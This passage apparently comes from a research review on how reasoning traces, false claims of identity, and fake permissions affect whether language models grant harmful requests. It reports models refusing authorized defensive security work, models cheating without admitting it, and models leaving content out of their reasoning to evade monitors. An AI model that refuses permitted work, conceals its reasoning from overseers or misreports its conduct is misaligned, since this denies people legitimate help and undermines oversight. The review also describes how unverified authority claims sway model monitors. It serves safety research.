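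Reasoning can also make a model harder to persuade. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted persuasion better in thinking mode, on both factual questions and matters of opinion, but the study didn't use harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. Their refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

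The large increase in harmful answers that Yong and Bach found therefore seems to come from training on reasoning without enough safety examples, and is probably not an inevitable effect of reasoning. Newer models might still reason their way to helping when a user supplies a persuasive argument. To find out, researchers would need to compare the models' reasoning traces on matched harmful requests with and without the argument.

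### Whether the written reasons drive the answer

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so all of this evidence is open to question. The model might decide to help before it writes a justification, or weigh the harm without writing about it.

The model's written reasoning has some influence. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that a small DeepSeek reasoning model refused. They steered the model away from refusing and varied what they did with its written reasoning.

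| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Newly written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written under steering, then reused | 48% |

When the researchers changed only the text (last row), the model complied with nearly half of the requests. The original reasoning, by contrast, made steering less effective than it was with no reasoning. But Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Text can influence an answer even if the reasons stated in it don't. They didn't test, for instance, whether deleting the ethical arguments from a trace would make the model comply.

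*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) gives a competing account of when refusal fails. In reasoning models with poor safety records, a probe's refusal score stayed about as high during the reasoning as it did in safer models, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. If that is the usual pattern, excuses in the middle of a trace don't remove the refusal by themselves, and the failure looks more like refusal suppression. This is hard to reconcile with Yong and Bach's finding that compliance rises at each excuse, although the two studies used different models and measurements. The reasoning still mattered in some way, because cutting it short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

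A model may also judge whether a request is harmful without writing that judgment down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a transformer, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes, so only very long computations have to go through the written reasoning. Recognizing a harmful request seems to take a short computation, since Zhao and colleagues could read harmfulness at the end of the instruction, before the model had written anything. A trace that doesn't mention harm is therefore only weak evidence that the model failed to recognize it.

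Models have quickly become better at working things out without writing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model could presumably also weigh a user's argument against the risk of harm without writing it down, though AISI tested mathematics and not harm judgments.

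Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their limited control as reassuring for safety. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found by December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

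When a model's trace doesn't mention harm, asking the model directly may not reveal whether it judged the request harmful. In tests of whether models cheat on tasks, AISI found that they often cheated without reasoning about it in writing and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A model may have less reason to hide its judgment of someone else's request than to hide its own misconduct. Still, the result suggests that neither a trace that doesn't mention harm nor a later denial proves that a persuasive prompt changed the model's judgment. A trace that calls the request harmful just before the model helps is better evidence, because it at least shows that the model had the relevant information available when it answered.

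## Whether models believe claimed roles and permissions, and how far they should

For false context to work by changing a model's judgment, the model must believe the claim, judge the request less harmful because of it, and then comply. But a model may believe the claim without changing its harm judgment, or comply without believing the claim.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a user's claim to be a locksmith. Suppose also that real locksmiths misuse the answer 1% of the time, while people who falsely claim to be locksmiths misuse it 20% of the time, since many of them had a reason to lie. The chance of misuse is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. This is only slightly below the model's starting estimate of 10%, even though it rates the claim as more likely true than false.

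### Accepting a role without granting anything

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested the first and last links by telling each of five models that they had helped develop it. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, answered them in technical detail, and checked whether the model now accepted the claim.

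| Model | Bare claim | Test written by the model | Verdict | Permissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | rejected | yes, but only as a test of knowledge | cannot verify | not applicable |
| Claude | rejected | refused to write one | cannot verify | not applicable |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | rejected | yes | verified | said nothing would change |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | rejected | yes | verified | said nothing would change |
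| Llama 3.2 | rejected | yes | accepted | still refused to reveal secrets |

The answers combined public information about the model families with general engineering knowledge. Some questions were about supposedly private details, and the models had no records to check the answers against. Claude refused to write a test, citing this lack of records, while Qwen welcomed the user back to the development team.

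Accepting the role didn't seem to make the models more permissive. But the study covers five models and reports no repeated runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Qwen and Mistral only described what they would permit. People's descriptions of their own future conduct are unreliable, and we shouldn't trust a model's without checking either. Llama refused real requests for items such as API keys and internal addresses, but it was running on the researchers' own computer and probably had no such secrets to reveal.

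It's also unclear whether the three models actually believed the claim. The user had asked for a test and a verdict, so they may have answered "verified" just because it was the natural way to finish the exercise. Decoders like those of Choi and colleagues, which read a model's representation of its user from its activations, could help check this.

Kulkarni and Tawade describe the broader problem in *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs* (June 2026). As Abbas and Xu summarize it, models can change their behavior in response to claims about identity or permission that they can't independently verify. A quiz doesn't remove the problem, because anyone can look up the answers or get another model to write them.

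### Permission in a hiring system

Unlike a claimed profession, a claimed permission need not change the model's judgment of harm. If a manager is entitled to waive a rule, the model can follow the waiver even if it judges the waiver unwise. Handling such claims well therefore depends on whether the model can tell who is entitled to do what.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models a rule for shortlisting job candidates from their resumes. A user without the authority to change the rule then told the models to drop a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt also stated that no user could change the rule, or listed which users could. It fell to about 1% when the system also replaced the spaces in the user's text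 with a symbol, to show the model exactly which words came from the user.

The 65% figure is less alarming than it looks because the prompt in that condition didn't say who was allowed to change the rule. The models couldn't know that this user lacked permission, so they defaulted to doing what the user asked. The drop to 6% shows that most of the failures came from missing information, not from an inability to respect authority.

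The researchers also had users pose as the policy administrator by typing an administrator's identifier in their requests. The real identifier came from the software, outside the user's text. When the models had the list of permissions, they rarely obeyed the impostors, and marking the user's text made this even rarer. With both protections, three of the four models followed every request from a real administrator. The models could evidently give a permission different weight depending on where it appeared in the prompt, if they were told which part to check.

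Roy and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with their stated reasons. This part of the audit included instructions hidden in resumes as well as requests from users. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the justification had a new problem, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. Some of this may be true by definition, since no honest justification for an unauthorized decision could fit both the resume and the permissions. But in one example, after the user asked for an exception, the model changed its record of the candidate's qualifications from not met to met. An accurate record would have listed them as unmet but waived.

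This resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found in reasoning traces. Roy and colleagues caution that the model's stated reasons don't reveal its internal reasoning, so it may have changed only what it wrote.

### Claims attached to harmful requests

Unauthorized shortlisting is a mild harm, but *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested claims of authorization on more dangerous requests. Nine open models acted as monitors, approving or refusing each request without carrying it out. An unsupported report that the request was authorized raised approval in every model. Average approval rose from 15.6% to 29.8% for 754 harmful prompts, and from 53.0% to 73.5% for 250 unsafe actions by software agents.

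It's hard to see how authorization could legitimately matter for most of the harmful prompts. A supervisor's consent doesn't make a scam harmless. But Hu's monitors gave a single answer on whether a request was safe and authorized, so a monitor might have approved because it judged the request safer or because it treated the decision as someone else's. Asking about safety and authorization separately would distinguish these reasons.

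No published experiment seems to vary only a claimed profession while measuring both the model's judgment and its compliance. The closest experiment, in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), varies how obvious the wrongdoing is in a request. It used 270 research scenarios, such as fabricating data or misusing peer review, each with one legitimate version and four improper versions that ranged from blatant to well hidden. Eight models first judged whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct, then received the same requests as ordinary tasks in separate conversations.

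The models classified 98% of the most blatant requests as misconduct and refused 85% of them. They also classified 91% of the best-hidden requests as misconduct, but refused only about a third of them. Meguimtsop and Acuna compared each model's judgment of a prompt with its response to that prompt, and found that models complied with 66% of the best-hidden requests they had classified as misconduct. Of all the improper requests that a model classified as misconduct, the share it carried out ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o.

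The framing of the request was present both times, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of a stripped-context rerun. It looks like good evidence that the last link often fails, meaning that models grant requests they judge to be wrong. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the models also called about a quarter of the legitimate requests misconduct, so being asked about misconduct may itself have prompted some of the positive answers. A model also may not form the judgment unless asked to. When the researchers told the models to assess each request before responding, refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of legitimate ones rose only from 2% to 6%. Either the models had been overriding a judgment they had already made, or they had not made one until they were told to.

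In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for requests with both innocent and harmful uses. Whenever a model had given an unsafe answer, they showed it the prompt again and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. They counted choosing a full answer as a failure to detect the risk, and either of the other choices as a failure to act on it. Both kinds of failure were common among the 20 models tested, in proportions that varied widely. GPT-5.4's were more often failures to act on the risk.

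### When a changed judgment is an error

It's tempting to treat any drop in a model's harm judgment after an unverified claim as a sign that the model has been fooled. But claims can be evidence even when nobody can check them. How much a claim should change the estimate depends on who makes it:

odds of misuse after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

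This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask how to open a lock are burglars, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 9. If half of the honest people and a tenth of the burglars say they are locksmiths, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the odds for someone who says so fall to 1 to 45.

| | Burglars | Honest people | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be a locksmith | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |
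| Make no such claim | 90 | 450 | 16.7% |

With a harm of 20 and a benefit of 1, as in the earlier decision rule, helping all the self-described locksmiths does 200 units of harm and 450 units of good. The model is right to revise its judgment and help, even though it also helps 10 burglars. A researcher who looked only at those 10 conversations would record them all as successful jailbreaks.

The second row shows that if claiming a profession is good evidence of honesty, not mentioning one counts against a person. The 450 honest people who didn't mention a profession now look more suspicious than they did before professions were considered, and applying the rule means refusing them.

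A changed judgment is an error when the model uses the wrong ratio. If burglars make the claim as often as honest people do, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%. A model that lowers it to 2.2% has been fooled, whether or not the particular user is lying. The ratio exceeds 1 when burglars make the claim more often than honest people do. If 60% of the burglars but only 20% of the honest people volunteered a profession, 60 burglars and 180 honest people would make the claim, and the chance of misuse among them would be 25%. This might be why some models become more wary when users vouch for their own good character.

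A model can also be misled if it treats several claims from one user as independent evidence. Suppose a user states a profession, a protective purpose and an employer's permission, each with a ratio of 0.2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.008, which lowers the chance of misuse from 10% to under 0.1%. This calculation is valid only if the claims are independent among honest users and among malicious ones. Someone prepared to invent a profession will readily invent a permission too, as the operators in the 2025 espionage case did, so the second and third claims add almost nothing to the first.

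### Why free claims lose their value

A ratio of 0.2 is unlikely to last. Once burglars learn that mentioning a profession gets them an answer, more of them will do it, because typing the extra sentence takes almost no effort. If a share x of the 100 burglars make the claim, helping everyone who makes it does 100x × 20 units of harm and 450 units of good. The policy stops being worthwhile when x reaches 22.5%. At 50%, burglars and honest people make the claim equally often, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

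The drift may be only partial. Many people with bad intentions are lazy or don't know which story works, and they may not find out if a model gives a claimed profession a little weight without saying so. Evidence that is harder to fake can also keep its value for longer. For example, an hour of detailed discussion about repairing an old lock gives the model more information about a user than a job title stated at the start.

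Automation weakens these points. A program that rewrites requests until one succeeds will find the stories that work without its owner needing to know them. A second model can supply convincing technical detail, so knowledge of a trade is also becoming easier to imitate.

### Why some harms call for refusal whatever the user claims

Helping is worthwhile when the odds of misuse are below B/H. With starting odds of 1 to 9, a claim is strong enough to justify helping only if its ratio is below 9B/H.

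| Harm of one misuse, if the benefit is 1 | Ratio must be below | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | No claim is needed |
| 20 | 0.45 | Honest users make the claim over 2 times as often |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | Over 111 times as often |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | Over 111,000 times as often |

A plausible claim can reasonably tip the decision when the potential harm is moderate, but no claim that anyone can type could be strong enough evidence when the harm would be catastrophic. Nobody could reliably estimate the strength of that evidence anyway. Saying that the answer will save a thousand lives doesn't justify the request either, because anyone can type that too.

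This is the best justification for rules that hold regardless of context, such as Anthropic's ban on helping to create bioweapons. A model following such a rule will sometimes refuse a genuine vaccine researcher, but those refusals are worth accepting when H is large enough.

### Context that changes what is harmful

Models shouldn't ignore context in every case, because people's judgments of harm depend on it. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired harmful-looking requests with descriptions of the situations behind them. It based the descriptions on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether sharing information is appropriate by the setting and the people involved. The context had a large and statistically significant effect on how people judged the same requests.

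According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark contains 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pairing of request and context. Seven models, none newer than August 2024, agreed with the human majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the pairings. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models notably disagreed with the human judges in the safe contexts, which suggests the models are too cautious.

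*CASE-Bench* tests how models judge the harm of a request in a given context, but a deployed model also has to decide whether the context is true. A model could agree with people on every item and still be easy to fool, because an attacker could write out one of the safe contexts.

*OpenSafeIntent* has a similar limitation. Uppaal and colleagues wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. They credited models for helping fully with the benign version, within limits with the ambiguous one, and little or not at all with the malicious one. But only the wording of the prompt conveys the benign intent, and a malicious user can choose the same wording.

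Their results on the ambiguous versions suggest a way to rely less on the user's story. Models that answered the risky question in general terms gave unsafe answers 58% of the time, slightly more often than models that answered it directly (52%). When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% of answers were unsafe. For instance, a model could help a user who says they're locked out of a house find a locksmith and prove that they live there. Such an answer does little harm if the user is lying and some good if they aren't, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to believe them. In the decision rule, this reduces H instead of q.

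The models chose how to respond, so the gap between general and safer answers may partly reflect which requests suited each kind of answer. A safer substitute also doesn't help a professional who needs exactly what they asked for.

### What distrust costs honest professionals

Security work shows the problem most clearly, because defenders have to discuss attacks in the same words attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a US student cyber defense competition. Every prompt came from someone defending a system with permission, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and unhelpful answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of the requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware.

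Stating the truth about the competition didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned a defensive role or authorization and 11.6% of the others. Students may have explained themselves mostly when a request sounded dangerous, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the statement backfired. Better evidence is that refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the statement. Even this may exaggerate the effect, because they describe rewording prompts that the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any change.

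The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports the same pattern with a stated research purpose, which made some models refuse a harmless paraphrasing task more often. The test used 100 items and four models, most of them now old.

These results seem to conflict with Hu's, where a claim of authorization made approval more likely. The studies used different models, and in Hu's external tests the claim was a report of a supervisor's decision, whereas the students vouched for themselves. Models may be less likely to accept a user's word about themselves than a note that presents the matter as settled. Giving the same models the same claim in both forms could test this.

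Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks. If attackers make such claims more often than professionals do, the ratio is above 1 and suspicion is a sound policy for the general public, but it still fails every student in the competition. Attackers can also switch to a model without safety training, while defenders usually have to use one their organization has approved.

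Many refusals of harmless requests look avoidable. *RefusalBench*, which tests models on questions about biological research, lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 therefore refuses far more harmless prompts than Grok 4.20, but at most 5 percentage points more of the clearly dangerous ones. These figures don't show how the models handle requests where the right response depends on who is asking.

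### Developers' rules on unverified claims

Anthropic's constitution says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing but should still consider what people claim about themselves. The exercise of imagining 1,000 senders already accounts for the odds that a claim is true, if Claude imagines everyone who would send that message with that claim in it. The constitution allows more latitude to a user who asks about maximum medication doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it also notes that people pose as doctors to get past refusals.

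It is stricter about claims of authority. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should examine requests to loosen its behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. People who intend harm have a strong reason to lie to get more help but hardly any reason to lie to get less, so Claude can accept a request for extra caution from almost anyone.

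OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions by authority. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, and quoted text, attached files and the output of software tools have no authority by default. A permission pasted into a message therefore doesn't have the authority of the person it names. The same principle worked in the hiring audit, where the genuine identifier came from outside the user's text. The ranking doesn't determine how far a model should believe a user's claimed profession, because a locksmith who asks about locks isn't claiming any authority over the model.

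When a user lies, developers also have to decide who is to blame for the result. Anthropic's distinction between harm that Claude causes and harm that others commit with its help seems to imply that a user who lies to get help bears much of the responsibility, and that a model does no wrong if it acted sensibly on the information it had. We usually judge people the same way; for example, we don't blame a locksmith who opens a door for someone with a convincing forged lease.

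But shifting the blame doesn't reduce the harm, and the 10 burglars in the earlier example do 200 units of it whoever is at fault. A developer can reasonably consider responsibility when judging a mistake after the fact, but it needs to know how likely a claim is to be false when deciding how many such mistakes to allow.

### Checking users outside the conversation

A user's claim to be a professional is weak evidence when anyone can make it, but developers can strengthen it somewhat by making it harder to fake. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic then decides who counts as a professional before the conversation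 starts, so persuading the model is no longer enough to be treated as one.

An application is a better filter because a burglar can't pass it by typing a sentence. Suppose honest organizations are 100 times as likely to apply and be accepted as malicious ones. The ratio is then 0.01, and a 10% chance of misuse drops to about 0.1%. By the formula above, helping is worthwhile for harms up to 900 times the benefit, compared with 9 times when a claim carries no information. The figure of 100 is invented, but a real check could plausibly come much closer to it than a job title in a prompt. A known customer also has something to lose, because the developer can investigate misuse and withdraw access.

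The model still has to learn the result of the check in a form that users can't imitate. Abbas and Xu recommend that a separate system always supply identity and that nothing written in a conversation can create or change it. Roy and colleagues add that the surrounding software should enforce permissions for important actions, because some of their models occasionally obeyed the wrong person even with clear rules in the prompt.

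Even careful verification of applicants establishes only who they are, and a verified professional can still intend harm. An employee can misuse an organization's access, and a thief can steal it. A state-backed group with time and money might set up a security company that passes the check. For the most severe harms, a verified identity may therefore still be too weak a reason to help.

The filter also excludes honest people who don't belong to a recognized organization. Independent researchers and small charities may find it hard to qualify. So might the students in the cyber defense competition, who were doing authorized work but weren't a company. Those who don't qualify have to use the public model, where their own statements are the only evidence of who they are.
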